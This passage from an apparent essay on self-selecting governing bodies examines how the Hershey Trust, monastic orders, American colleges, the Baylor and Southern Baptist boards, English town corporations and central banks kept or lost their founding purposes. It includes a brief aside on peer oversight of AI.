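The chocolate-maker Milton Hershey founded a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909 and later gave its trust control of his company. The trust's board chooses its own members. In July 2002, when the trust held about 31 per cent of the company's shares but 77 per cent of the votes, the board announced that it wanted to sell the company, mainly because more than half of the school's fund was in a single stock.

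People in the town of Hershey protested, fearing for their jobs. The state attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale and won a temporary injunction in September. On 17 September the board voted 10–7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley. Pennsylvania then passed a law requiring notice and court approval for any future sale.

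An outsider had clearly corrected the trustees, but they may not have needed it. The trust was founded to look after the children, and a more diversified fund might have done that more safely. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick (2008) estimated from share prices that blocking the sale cost the trust over $850 million. Hansmann and Thomsen objected that this estimate relied on a brief period around one event, and that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. This is a fair defence of the company's performance, but it does not show that it was prudent to keep so much of a school's money in one company.

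Later attorneys general dealt with more ordinary failings. A 2013 settlement tightened the rules on conflicts of interest after an investigation into the trust's purchase of a struggling golf course, among other matters. Under a 2016 settlement, several long-serving board members agreed to leave, and the board accepted ten-year limits on service and caps on pay.

The school's former pupils had tried to enforce an earlier agreement themselves, but in 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that their association had no standing to sue. That left the attorney general as the main outside check on the board, whose members still choose their own successors.

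## How have religious orders kept or lost their rule over centuries?

Monasteries have chosen their own members and leaders for far longer than any foundation has controlled a company. Benedict of Nursia wrote his rule for monks in Italy around 530, and communities still live by it. The rule sets out details such as the hours of prayer and a daily pound of bread, so it is much easier to tell whether monks have kept it than whether the Ford Foundation has served "the public welfare".

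### How an order perpetuates itself

Fordham's *The Rule of St. Benedict* requires a newcomer to wait at the door for four or five days and then spend a year on probation, during which an elder reads him the whole rule three times. He may leave after each of the first two readings, but not once he has promised to keep the rule. Benedictine houses now add a trial stay of a few months before that year and three years of temporary vows after it. The full members then vote on whether to admit him permanently. A new trustee, by contrast, may cast a first vote after reading the deed once.

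The full members, who live in the monastery, also elect the abbot who runs it. A typical board, by contrast, is a handful of people supervising an organisation they don't live in. For most of the orders' history, though, lay brothers, who did much of the manual work, had no vote. *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) mentions groupthink, power games and the difficulty of leaving as risks of living together.

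Benedict did not fully trust elections. His rule accepts an abbot chosen either by the whole community or by "some part of the community with sounder judgment, however small", in the translation in PALNI's *The Appointment of the Abbot*, but it does not specify who identifies that part. If the whole community elects someone who will tolerate its vices, the local bishop, neighbouring abbots or other Christians nearby must block the election and install someone better.

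The Cistercians, who broke away from a Benedictine house in 1098, made this emergency power routine. The Order of Saint Benedict's *Charta Caritatis* gives their constitution, the Charter of Charity, in English. The abbot of each founding house had to inspect its daughter houses every year, a practice called visitation. He could correct breaches of the rule but could not take or use a house's property without its consent. All the abbots met annually in a general chapter, which could suspend or depose any of them. An abbot who ignored four warnings lost his office. Four other abbots inspected the abbot of Cîteaux, the head house, and the general chapter could remove even him.

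Other orders, such as the Premonstratensians, copied the annual meetings and visits, according to The Cistercians in Yorkshire. In 1215 a church council told monks everywhere to hold regular chapters and appoint visitors. The visitors came from outside the house but shared its way of life, so they knew what to look for but often had the same blind spots.

### The Benedictine abbeys

Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, collected records of all 133 abbeys of Benedictine monks known to have existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys had lasted 604 years on average. They then excluded the years before 1000, when Benedictine life was not yet distinct, and counted an abbey that reopened after a complete closure as a new one, which gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

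| Reason for closure | Foundations | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None: still open | 25 | 287 so far |
| Outside force, mainly the Reformation and state closures | 79 | 568 |
| Voluntary closure | 6 | 540 |
| Mismanagement: debt, indiscipline or too few recruits | 20 | 387 |
| Change into a collegiate church | 11 | 313 |
| Loss of control, such as a hostile takeover by another house | 9 | 325 |

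Mismanagement closed 13 per cent of the foundations, and internal failures of all kinds ended about a quarter. The 11 that became collegiate churches are the clearest cases of drift. The clergy of a collegiate church could own private property and no longer had to live as monks, so a community could keep its buildings and income while giving up the rule. Rost and colleagues suspect that the leaders' desire for wealth caused most of these changes.

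One view is that the abbeys lasted mainly because of internal controls: shared values, careful selection, long training and the monks' votes. On this view, visitation supports these controls because monks experience it more as help than as policing.

The sample includes abbeys that closed, so it avoids the usual survivorship bias. But counting from the year 1000 reintroduces a little of that bias, because it excludes 14 abbeys that had closed or changed form by the early eleventh century.

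State closures are a bigger problem for the finding that internal failure was rare, because an abbey that Bavaria shut in 1803 could not fail by itself in 1850. The German princes took every men's abbey in Catholic Germany at about that time, according to Catholic Online's *Suppression of Monasteries in Continental Europe*. One way to allow for this is to count failures per year of abbey life. The 150 abbeys lasted a combined total of about 69,400 years, and 40 failed from within, one for every 1,735 years. At that rate, an abbey that no outsider closed would have had about a 75 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. Internal failure was therefore still rare after allowing for state closures.

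The rate of internal failure varied widely over time. By the dates in the study's appendix, about seven in ten of the internal failures fell between 1417 and 1590, and only four came after 1600. The Swiss abbeys formed a congregation, a union that inspects its members, in 1602, and the Bavarian abbeys did so in 1684. This timing fits the idea that these inspections, called visitations, help. But failures may also have become rarer because the Reformation had already closed many weak houses and Catholic rulers protected the rest.

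Some of the classifications are debatable too. The study counts Kastl, in Bavaria, as a voluntary closure, although the appendix notes earlier mismanagement there. It also has no comparison group of similar houses with different rules, so it cannot separate the effect of good governance from that of owning extensive farmland.

The study's main limitation is that it measures survival, so an abbey whose monks ignored the rule for two centuries counts as a success if it stayed open. Rost and colleagues also cite the chief inspector of the Swiss abbeys as evidence that serious problems are now rare. He could not remember any mismanagement in his eight years in the post, but he was hardly a neutral witness.

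Careful training is also useless without recruits. Weingarten, one of the 25 abbeys still open when the study appeared, closed in 2010 because it had so few monks. The Durango Herald reported that Himmerod, a Cistercian abbey founded in 1134, had six monks at the time of the decision to close it, down from about 30 in the 1970s. The sociologist Isabelle Jonveaux found that about 30 per cent of the contemplative monasteries in one survey had closed within twenty years, according to Pater Alkuin's *Dramatic abbey closures. More to come* (2026). A board of five can nearly always find another member, so unlike a monastery, it can continue after the public has lost interest in its purpose.

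### The Cistercians leave, and then relax

In 1098 Robert, the abbot of Molesme in Burgundy, left with some of his monks to start the house later called Cîteaux. According to the Cistercian Order's founding narrative, they wanted to follow Benedict's rule more freely. Robert had founded Molesme as a reformed house about 1075, and gifts had made it rich within a generation. At Cîteaux the monks refused tithes and the labour of serfs, gave up furs, shortened the services and went back to manual work. The pope soon ordered Robert to return to Molesme, and the others carried on without him. Most of the evidence against Molesme comes from those who left, and historians have argued that the Cistercians called their move a reform only in retrospect.

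In 1132, thirteen monks at St Mary's Abbey in York wanted a stricter life. Their abbot refused, so they left and founded Fountains Abbey, which joined the Cistercians. Thurstan, the archbishop of York, supported them. In a letter quoted on the Cistercians in Yorkshire website, he denied that they were breaking their vows, since they were leaving "a place where the opportunity of sin is too great".

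Two centuries later the Cistercians themselves needed reform. In 1335 Pope Benedict XII, a former Cistercian abbot, issued new rules for the order, described in McGuire's *The Cistercians in the later Middle Ages*. Monks had been dividing their dormitories into private cells, and the pope gave them three months to tear the cells down. He banned any division of the monastery's income among the monks and made abbots show their accounts to the senior monks once a year. An abbot could no longer borrow money without the community's seal as well as his own.

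A group of abbots objected to the second seal as a dangerous novelty. They used the founding text to resist reform, quoting Benedict's rule to argue that all authority in a monastery belonged to the abbot. In 1336 the general chapter complained that some abbots were rejecting the pope's changes. In 1371, 1375 and 1377 it dealt with the eating of meat, which the early Cistercians had forbidden, so many monks were presumably still eating it. In 1418 the chapter lamented that the order had fallen into ruin, but put off discussing what to do because too few abbots had come.

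McGuire reads these records more kindly, as signs of a lively order that still judged itself by its founding documents. That seems fair, since the monks knew what the rule required and admitted breaking it, which left later reformers something to appeal to. But annual visits had not stopped the decline, probably because an abbot who ate meat at home was unlikely to punish it elsewhere.

### The Observant Franciscans

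The Franciscans changed how they lived while keeping every word of their rule. Francis of Assisi's rule of 1223 forbade his friars to own anything, even in common, or to accept money. In his testament he also told them not to add interpretations to the rule. Four years after his death, Pope Gregory IX declared the testament not binding and let agents hold money on the friars' behalf. A later pope took legal ownership of the order's property so that friars could use houses without owning them. By the fourteenth century, many friars lived in large town convents with a steady income.

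Friars known as the Spirituals attacked these arrangements openly and lost. In 1318 the authorities burned four of them at Marseille. The Observants, so called because they wanted to observe the rule strictly, began more quietly. In 1368 the head of the order allowed a lay brother, Paoluccio Trinci, to live in poverty at a remote hermitage in central Italy. Others joined him, and the movement spread through Italy and beyond.

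At first the Observants remained under superiors who did not share their aims, much like the two revisers on the five-seat board, who lose every vote as long as the majority backs its own side. In 1415 a church council let the French Observants have their own superiors, and in 1446 the pope extended this to the whole movement. In 1517, about 150 years after the reform began, Pope Leo X split the order and gave the Observants' leader the title of head of the Franciscans. The other friars, the Conventuals, continued separately. Eleven years after the split, the pope approved a new branch, the Capuchins, whose founders thought the Observants had become lax.

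### Abbots imposed by kings and popes

Many monasteries lost the right to choose their leader. From the fourteenth century, popes increasingly gave abbeys to outsiders, often bishops or courtiers, who drew the income as "commendatory abbots" but did not live as monks. In France, a 1516 agreement let the king nominate most abbots, and by the Revolution most men's abbeys there had a commendatory abbot. The monks still trained novices, but the abbot had little reason to want more monks, because each extra one cost money he could have kept.

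This was capture through appointment by the kind of outside authority that might have served as a check. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the Swiss abbey of Engelberg. *Back to the Future* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) used historical biographies to class its abbots since 1120 as good or bad. Seven of the ten whose elections outsiders had manipulated were classed as bad, compared with four of the 29 who won free elections.

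The numbers are small, and outsiders may have interfered mostly when the abbey was already in trouble. The abbey also published one of the two histories the study relied on, and monks might remember an imposed abbot unkindly. Still, the gap is large and suggests that self-selection protected these monks' purpose better than appointment by outsiders did.

In 1419 Ludovico Barbo, whom the pope had made abbot of Santa Giustina in Padua, formed a union of reformed Italian abbeys. Its general chapter appointed abbots for short terms. This protected the abbeys because it left no lifetime post for a pope to give away, but it also meant that the monks of each house no longer elected their own abbot.

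### Where correction came from

The year of training, the shared prayers and the written rule have lasted best. The ban on meat, the common dormitory and farm work have lasted much less well, possibly because anyone can see when a house skips a ceremony, while comforts can grow a little every year without anybody deciding on them. Some abbeys have also recently replaced life terms for abbots with 12-year terms.

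None of these seven corrections began with a vote of the sitting leadership. Four of them, Cîteaux, Fountains, the Observants and the Capuchins, began with people who withdrew from an existing community. A pope imposed the reform of 1335, and Barbo came to Padua from outside. The French reformer Armand-Jean de Rancé was himself a commendatory abbot, who had received the abbey of La Trappe as a boy. In the 1660s he trained and took his vows at another abbey, Perseigne, then returned to La Trappe as an abbot bound by the rule and made it one of the strictest houses in Europe.

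These are famous cases, however, and successful routine discipline leaves less of a record. Engelberg's bad abbots lasted 7.5 years on average and its good ones 19.4, a difference that Inauen and colleagues credit to visitation and pressure from the monks. Peer inspection may therefore be better at removing a bad leader than at correcting a habit that the inspectors share. AI oversight bodies could have the same weakness if they inspected one another.

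Leaving worked for the monks because they could pursue the same purpose elsewhere, given a patron, some land and permission from a bishop or pope. But trustees who resign from a foundation or a company's oversight body leave the endowment or voting shares with the majority they disagreed with.

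## What happened to the missions of colleges whose boards choose themselves?

American colleges allow a fairer comparison between ways of choosing a board than foundations or monasteries do, because hundreds of them began with much the same purpose, to educate students in a Protestant faith. At some, the trustees chose their own successors, while at others churches, alumni or state governments chose the trustees.

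Most of the leading colleges of this kind are now secular. *The Decline and Fall of the Christian College*, by the Catholic priest James Burtchaell, and *The Soul of the American University*, by the Protestant historian George Marsden, both published in First Things, trace how this happened. Both men regret the loss, which may colour their accounts, although Marsden grants that the old colleges were meagre places that needed to change.

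### Vanderbilt and the bishops

Burtchaell's main case is Vanderbilt University in Nashville. A convention of Southern Methodists planned it in 1872 and put its trustees under the supervision of the church's bishops. But the bishops declined to sponsor it, and most of the money came from the shipping and railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt. The trustees elected their own successors and sent the names to a church board for confirmation.

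James Kirkland, who ran the university from 1893, was a practising Methodist who wanted the best scholars he could get, whatever their denomination. In 1904 a bishop complained that 11 of the 19 teachers in one division were not Methodists. Kirkland assured the trustees that the university was a trust committed to the Methodist Church. Four months later, when he wanted a grant from a fund, he told it that the trustees chose their own successors and that "no law exists requiring that they be Methodists".

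In 1905 the board decided to have no more than five bishops as members and to choose them itself. The bishops later tried to veto some of the board's decisions and sued when it rejected their authority. They won at trial, but in 1914 the Tennessee Supreme Court ruled for the university. The court relied heavily on the church's small financial contribution and its failure to use its supervisory powers for three decades, which shows that an outside check can lapse if nobody uses it.

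Methodists were still better represented on the board than anywhere else at Vanderbilt. Burtchaell argues that this made no difference, because Kirkland had persuaded the trustees that deferring to the church would hold the university back. That is closer to capture by a manager than to drift, and a rule requiring Methodist trustees would not have prevented it.

### The order of changes

Burtchaell found a similar sequence at other Protestant colleges between about 1870 and 1910. An ambitious president looked for money that the church could not or would not provide, and laymen replaced clergy on the board. The college stopped describing itself as Methodist or Presbyterian and called itself Christian, and later merely religious. Compulsory chapel continued for a while out of habit. About a generation after the break, new teachers, hired for their scholarship alone, saw no reason to keep what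 was left. Most of the people who began the process were believers who expected the faith to survive it.

Some charters left room for colleges to move away from their religious missions long before they did. The charters of Princeton, Brown and Columbia barred religious tests for teachers, yet for years these colleges turned away candidates whose beliefs or behaviour did not fit. No one appealed to the written rule until attitudes changed. The founders apparently saw no need to write down a purpose that everyone around them shared.

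A clearly written purpose did not ensure loyalty to it either. Lundin's *Why Christ Was Expelled* (1994) describes a plaque at Duke University that lists the university's aims, which include asserting a faith in the union of knowledge and religion set forth in the teachings of Jesus Christ. Burtchaell's *The Decline and Fall of the Christian College (II)*, in First Things, describes a president's inauguration at an unnamed university whose plaque has the same wording. The board chairman read the founding aims aloud but left out part of them. The trustees of the Duke Endowment, by contrast, read their whole deed every year.

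### Was self-selection the cause?

At Harvard, the Corporation, which manages the university, chose its own members, while graduates had elected the larger Board of Overseers since 1865. According to Burtchaell, the last Congregational minister left the Corporation in about 1884, and the number of clergy among the Overseers had fallen from fifteen to one by 1894. At Yale, ministers who chose their own successors admitted no layman until 1905. Election by graduates therefore did not keep clergy on Harvard's board, and self-selection may have delayed the admission of laymen at Yale.

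State universities are an even better test, because governors, legislatures or voters usually choose their boards. Most were broadly Protestant in practice, though they were not church colleges. Marsden cites an 1890 survey in which 22 of 24 state institutions held chapel services. By 1939 only 24 per cent of state universities and colleges did so, and 8 per cent required attendance. Among private colleges, Yale dropped compulsory chapel in 1926 and Princeton did not abandon it completely until 1964. If anything, the publicly chosen boards gave up the practice sooner.

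Money was a more likely cause. In 1905 Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million for professors' pensions, according to Christianity Today's *Who Paid for Secularization?* (2003), but denominational colleges could not take part. Only 51 institutions seemed to qualify at first. When the fund explained that a college merely "in sympathy" with a church would be eligible, Dickinson, Goucher, Bowdoin and others quickly gave up their formal ties. Similarly, when New York State offered grants to nonsectarian private colleges in the late 1960s, some 90 per cent of the state's Catholic colleges and universities declared themselves nonsectarian.

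The pensions cannot explain the whole change, since Harvard's boards had lost their clergy well before 1905. When the Carnegie fund asked denominational colleges whether their church connection helped religious life on campus, nearly all replied that it did little. The pensions probably led colleges to end church ties that were already weak.

Marsden puts more weight on these colleges' ambitions. Industry and government would pay for research, and research required specialists whose professional standing depended on other scholars, not on a church. Universities that hoped to serve the whole nation also struggled to justify turning away Catholics, Jews and unbelievers. Colleges that were content to stay small, such as Davidson, kept a strong church identity for much longer. A general loss of faith explains less, because over 60 per cent of Americans were still church members when Marsden wrote.

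Some colleges kept their religious character under either kind of board. Calvin College in Michigan, which belongs to the Christian Reformed Church, applied strict religious tests to all its teachers, according to a passage by Marsden quoted in National Catholic Register's *Secret Lessons of Religious Colleges*. Wheaton College in Illinois is not controlled by a denomination and its trustees choose their own successors, yet it has remained firmly evangelical. Nor was it poor, with an endowment of $159 million in 2002, according to Christianity Today's *Cracks in the Tower*. Both colleges kept hiring teachers who shared the faith, which seems to have mattered more than how they chose their trustees.

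### The Southern Baptist campaign

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, elects the trustees of its six seminaries rather than letting them choose their own successors. Its churches send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting, where they elect a president. The president appoints a Committee on Committees, which nominates a second committee, and that committee nominates trustees for every seminary and agency. The messengers then vote on the nominees.

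For years, presidents hardly used this power. Baptist Press, the denomination's own news service, reports in *25 years ago, conservative resurgence got its start* (2004) that W. A. Criswell, a conservative who won two terms in the late 1960s, let a denominational official supply the names. Paul Pressler, a Houston judge, and Paige Patterson, a theologian, realised that a faction that kept winning the presidency could eventually replace every board. They wanted the seminaries to teach inerrancy, the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors.

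In 1980, Pressler told supporters, "The bottom line is trustees, not resolutions" (Allen, 2013, *SBC leader compared to Martin Luther*). He expected three years of appointments to give the conservatives 60 per cent of the trustees. It took much longer, partly because only some of the seats came up each year.

Adrian Rogers, the conservatives' candidate, won the presidency in 1979 with 51 per cent of the vote. Conservatives won every later contest, once by only 692 votes out of 32,000. In 1987 the board of Southeastern Seminary in North Carolina met for the first time with a conservative majority. Christianity Today's *More Ferment Among Southern Baptists* reported that the board vowed to hire only believers in inerrancy, and that the president and the dean of the faculty announced they would leave. By 1994 every seminary and agency had a conservative head.

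Staggered terms at Southeastern gave the moderates eight years to organise and win back the presidency. They never won it back, and they stopped trying in 1990. Conservatives had gained control of every institution by repeatedly winning between 51 and about 60 per cent of the vote.

Whether this was capture depends partly on whom the boards were supposed to serve. Conservatives argued that they were correcting an earlier drift, and they had some evidence. Research by Nancy Ammerman, reviewed in Christianity Today (1991), found that the staff and trustees of the denomination's institutions were overwhelmingly moderate by 1978. The denomination's voters had therefore let its boards move away from many of its members for years. The seminaries also belonged to the denomination, so its members had a better claim to redirect them than an outside group would have had.

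But the new trustees enforced more than the founding documents. Teachers at Southern Seminary in Louisville had signed its confession, the Abstract of Principles, since 1859. In 1990 the trustees voted 36–14 to make new appointments, promotions and tenure depend on further statements drawn from a 1987 report (Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists*). At Southeastern, a faculty leader said that professors had already signed the articles in the seminary's charter and intended to teach under those terms. The losing side could also quote the founding text, as the Cistercian abbots who resisted reform in 1335 could.

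The seminaries have kept the purpose the conservatives gave them, but other results have been mixed. After a professor left Southern under threat of heresy charges in 1994, about 60 per cent of the faculty also left, Baptist News Global reported. But the seminary's enrolment, budget and endowment had all grown by 2013, according to Fox News' *Leader of Southern Baptist seminary marks 20 years*.

Southwestern Seminary in Texas, which Patterson led for part of the period, did much worse. *Southwestern Seminary Blames $140M Deficit on Overspending* (Christianity Today, 2023) describes a report by the seminary's trustees that found an operating deficit of $140 million between 2002 and 2022. The number of full-time Southern Baptist students fell by two thirds while expenses rose by a third. *Southwestern Seminary receives warning about accreditation* (Rash, 2023) reports that an accreditor warned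 the seminary in June 2023 about its finances and governing board. Trustees whom a faction selects for their doctrine may not be the best people to question a budget, though two seminaries are too few to establish a pattern.

### Baylor's escape

Baylor University in Waco, the world's largest Baptist university, faced the same campaign at the state level. The Baptist General Convention of Texas appointed all 48 of its trustees, so whoever won control of the convention could replace them. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Debate Over Control of Baylor University Divides Texas Baptists*, the trustees amended the charter in 1990 without asking the convention and left it only a quarter of the seats to appoint. The board would choose the other three quarters itself.

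Baylor's president, Herbert Reynolds, said the change was necessary to prevent a conservative takeover. Christianity Today's *Springtime for Baylor Still Lies Ahead* (2005), a sympathetic account from inside the university, nonetheless says it came about through "secret maneuvers" and caused great ill will. One pastor wrote that trustees who would not "take the risks that democracy entails" should consider whether they were truly Baptists. The objection has some force, since the trustees used power the convention had given them to stop the convention from replacing them.

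The convention accepted the new arrangement in 1991 and acknowledged that Baylor could amend its own rules without anyone's consent. Baylor now calls its trustees regents. The table lists the later changes, as described in Baptist News Global's *BGCT approves renegotiated agreement with Baylor University* (2011) and Baylor University's *Baylor Board of Regents Update*.

| Date | The convention's role | Who can be a regent |
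|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Elects a quarter of the regents and names four of the five people who nominate them | Baptists only |
| February 2011 | Unchanged | At least three quarters Baptist, the rest Christian |
| October 2011 | Still elects a quarter, but names two of the five nominators; Baylor may reject a regent for good cause | Unchanged |
| 2024 | Recommends regents, whom the board confirms | A majority Baptist, all Christian |

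The convention's leaders opposed the February 2011 change, but eight months later its messengers approved the revised agreement with hardly any dissent. The convention had little bargaining power because Baylor could already change its rules alone and the convention contributed little money, about $1.3 million a year by 2023 (Baylor University's *BGCT-Baylor Joint Statement on Special Relationship Agreement* (2023)).

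Baylor has defended its wider board membership as a way to recruit regents from a larger pool and represent its students better. About 16 per cent of the students were Catholic, according to Baptist Standard's *Baylor regents align board with expanded motto*, and membership of Texas Baptist churches was falling. These are reasonable grounds for adapting, but the change is also the first step in Burtchaell's sequence, from one denomination to Christianity in general. Baylor still requires every regent to be a Christian more than thirty years after its break, whereas Vanderbilt became secular within about a generation of its own break.

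Texas Baptists Committed's *Samford and Mississippi College Follow Baylor Example* reported that four other Baptist universities, Furman, Stetson, Samford and Mississippi College, made their boards self-perpetuating for the same reason. Furman and Stetson no longer have any religious affiliation, while Samford and Mississippi College still describe themselves as Christian. Counting Baylor, three of the five have kept a religious identity so far. All six seminaries under the convention's control have kept theirs, but a school that trains ministers is under much less pressure to become secular than a general university. Self-selection protected these universities from one faction, but it also left their boards free to give up their religious purpose.

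### The Harvard Corporation

Harvard lost its religious purpose long ago, and more recent critics have called its Corporation insular. A 1650 charter gave the Corporation seven members: the president, the treasurer and five fellows. Its members fill vacancies themselves, subject to the Overseers' consent. For most of the Corporation's history, fellows had no term limits. In December 2010, after large investment losses and criticism of its secrecy, the Corporation announced that it would grow to thirteen members and that fellows would normally serve no more than twelve years.

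The random-copying model gives a rough estimate of how much longer the extra seats could preserve disagreement on a board. If every seat is treated alike, a seven-member board split 4–3 takes about 26 appointments on average before all its members agree, and a thirteen-member board split 7–6 takes about 102. If members serve twelve years, that is roughly 44 years for the smaller board and 94 for the larger. Extra seats make no difference on a board whose members already agree.

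The criticism returned after Claudine Gay became Harvard's president in July 2023. Many people objected to her answers at a congressional hearing on antisemitism that December, and others accused her of plagiarism. The Corporation declared its unanimous support for her on 12 December, but she resigned three weeks later. The investor Bill Ackman, a Harvard graduate and donor, called for the Corporation's senior fellow, Penny Pritzker, and other members to resign, but Pritzker stayed. The board misjudged how its decision would look to outsiders. This is consistent with insularity, but an elected board under that much pressure could also make the same mistake.

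Harvard's graduates had a possible remedy, since they elect the Overseers, who must consent to new fellows. But an alumni committee nominates most candidates, and others need several thousand signatures to get on the ballot. In 2020, after a group campaigning about climate change won three of the thirty elected seats, Harvard limited candidates who qualify by petition to six seats. In early 2024, several critics of the university tried to get on the ballot, but none collected enough signatures.

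In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded changes to Harvard's governance, hiring and admissions, including an outside audit of the range of political views in each department. President Alan Garber replied that Harvard would not surrender its independence, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants. In May the education secretary, Linda McMahon, attacked Pritzker's leadership of the Corporation and her past service in a Democratic administration. Harvard sued over the funding, and in September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated Harvard's right to free speech. The administration appealed in December, and the dispute continued into 2026.

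A government that appoints a college's trustees can change the college's direction without going to court. In January 2023 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, named six new trustees to the thirteen-member board of New College, a small public college in Sarasota. Within a month, the board replaced the president. Supporters said the college was failing to attract students and needed a new direction, while critics called the changes a political takeover. Florida's voters can eventually elect a governor who would appoint different trustees, but Harvard's critics have no comparable way to replace its fellows.

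## What happened in town corporations, central banks and cooperatives?

In 1835 the British Parliament replaced 178 town governments in England and Wales, many of which had chosen their own members.

### England's closed corporations

A town corporation owned the town's property, ran its courts and often had a large say in who represented the town in Parliament. In a "closed" corporation, the mayor, aldermen and councillors filled vacancies themselves, usually by appointing people for life. The opening words of UK Parliament's *Municipal Corporations (England) Act 1835* give the corporations' broad but recognisable founding purpose, which was that their towns "might for ever be and remain well and quietly governed".

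A committee of MPs looked at a handful of boroughs in 1833. According to the abstract of the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on municipal corporations*, the committee cared more about whether corporations were useful than about exposing past abuses, and it found many defects. The Whig government then appointed a royal commission, whose members toured the country in pairs and investigated 285 towns.

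The commission's report of 1835 described some corporations as little more than "political engines" for keeping one party in power. They appointed magistrates along party lines and, in many boroughs, controlled who could sit on a jury. Catholics and Protestant Dissenters had gained the right to hold office in the late 1820s, but the commissioners found that corporations still systematically excluded them. Some corporations met in secret and bound their members by oath, so a resident who wanted to see the accounts might have to go to court.

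The commissioners also found corporations spending town funds on feasts and on salaries for officials who did very little. Some gave contracts to members or their relations and ran up avoidable debts. Leicester's corporation had spent about £10,000 on the parliamentary election of 1826 and mortgaged some of its property to pay for it. Many members thought the property belonged to the corporation rather than the town, so they may not have felt they were taking anything from anyone.

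The government had reasons to want a damning report. According to the Victorian Web, most of the closed corporations were in Tory hands, and the commission's secretary, Joseph Parkes, was a radical lawyer. Most of the commissioners were reformers too, but at least one disagreed with the rest. On 1 June 1835, days before the government introduced its bill, an MP asked Lord John Russell about a separate report from a single commissioner. According to Hansard, Russell replied that this report did not appear to follow the commission's instructions. The library catalogue CiNii lists the commission's second report as including "protests from certain Commissioners". The historian Francis Palgrave was one of the dissenters.

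The best-known attack on the report came from Sidney and Beatrice Webb, socialists who had no sympathy for Tory aldermen. In *The Manor and the Borough* (1908), they called the report, in effect, a party pamphlet presented as a judicial finding. They relied heavily on the commissioners' detailed accounts of individual towns, but thought the general report had picked out the worst cases and blamed self-election for all of them.

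The Webbs' comparison of towns supports them. Liverpool's corporation chose its own members and was one of the more capable in the country. Leeds also had a closed corporation, drawn from a narrow circle of Anglican Tory families, and even the commissioners acknowledged that its magistrates had a reputation for fairness. In Norwich and Ipswich, large numbers of freemen could vote, and many sold their votes. Self-election kept the majority party in power, whichever party that was, as in the model of the five-seat board. Nottingham's closed corporation, for example, was Whig.

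The commission probably exaggerated how badly closed corporations governed, but its evidence that they were insular is much stronger. Leeds is the most telling case because its corporation was honest and still excluded most of the town's leading Dissenters.

The act of 1835 gave the 178 boroughs councils elected by ratepayers, with a third of the councillors facing election each year. Councils had to publish their accounts and have them audited. The act also took most town charities away from the corporations and gave them to separate trustees. Because these changes came at once, nobody can tell how much of any later improvement was due to elections and how much to audits. Many elected councils were slow to build sewers because the ratepayers who elected them did not want to pay.

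Some co-optation survived because the House of Lords, where Tory peers attacked the bill as an assault on property and privilege, insisted on keeping aldermen. Under the compromise, the council chose the aldermen, who made up a quarter of its members and served for six years. On a council of 48, a party that held all 12 aldermanic seats needed only 13 of the 36 elected councillors for a majority. Parties used this to stay in power after losing elections, and Parliament abolished the system in most of England and Wales only in the 1970s.

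### The Bank of Italy's governor for life

Central banks mostly fall outside the scale of selection methods, but insiders have helped choose the heads of two of them.

| Post | Who chooses | Who else has a say | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of the Bank of Italy, until 2005 | The bank's Superior Council | The government had to approve | Unlimited |
| Governor of the Bank of Italy, since 2005 | The government | The council gives an opinion | Six years, renewable once |
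| President of a US Reserve Bank | Six of the bank's nine directors | The Board of Governors must approve | Five years, renewable |
| Governor of the Federal Reserve | The US president | The Senate must confirm | Up to 14 years |

Antonio Fazio joined the Bank of Italy in 1960 and became its governor in 1993. Only the Superior Council, the bank's board, could remove him, and he had chosen most of its members, according to European Sources Online. Romelli's index of independence gives higher scores to this kind of arrangement.

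In 2005 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and a smaller Italian bank, Banca Popolare Italiana, were competing to buy Banca Antonveneta. Antonio Fazio, the governor of the Bank of Italy, allowed the Italian bid against the advice of the central bank's analysts, according to Reuters' *ITALY/GERMANY*. Critics accused him of favouring the Italian bidder, but he maintained that he had acted properly. The Italian economists Alesina and Zingales argued in the Financial Times that the underlying fault was structural. Italian banks owned the central bank that regulated them, and nothing in its statute stopped a governor from protecting them against foreign competition in return for their support.

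They urged the Superior Council to vote on Fazio's future but expected his appointees to protect him. As they expected, most of the council expressed confidence in him on 29 September, and it declined to hold a special session on the affair (*Central Banking's Bank of Italy board supports Fazio*). Agence Europe (2005) reported that the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, had already called for Fazio to go, and that his government had earlier that month proposed ending the governor's unlimited term.

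Fazio resigned in December, after prosecutors began investigating his part in the takeover. A Milan court convicted him of market manipulation in 2011, and an appeal court later upheld the conviction but shortened his sentence. Pressure from magistrates, ministers and newspapers forced him out, while the one body with the legal power to dismiss him backed him almost to the end.

Parliament changed the Bank of Italy's rules within days of Fazio's departure. The law set fixed terms for the bank's top officials, made them take decisions collectively, and created a new procedure for appointing and removing the governor (*Central Banking's The new Banca d'Italia*). Fazio's successor, Mario Draghi, could have his six-year term renewed only once (Central Banking's *New rules for Bank of Italy chief*). But the reform left insiders largely in charge of the posts just below the governor, as the two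 appointments of January 2026 showed.

Fazio's case looks like the clearest example of co-optation defeating a power of removal. If the person under supervision picks the supervisors, their power to dismiss him does little to constrain him. A term limit would have helped because it takes effect without a vote against a colleague.

### Who chooses a Reserve Bank president?

Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks has nine directors, three of whom represent local banks. Since 2010, those three have had no vote on the choice of president. The other six appoint a finalist, and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors interviews that person before deciding whether to approve the appointment, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Presidential Searches and Reappointments*.

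Congress made that change partly because of events at the New York Fed. Stephen Friedman chaired its board while also serving as a director of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which came under the Fed's supervision in September 2008. He led the search for a new president, which ended in January 2009 with the choice of William Dudley, formerly Goldman's chief economist and by then a senior official at the New York Fed. Friedman also bought more Goldman shares during this period. He resigned in May 2009 and denied any impropriety. The circle of people involved was very small, though Dudley was well qualified and the case does not show that the search picked the wrong person.

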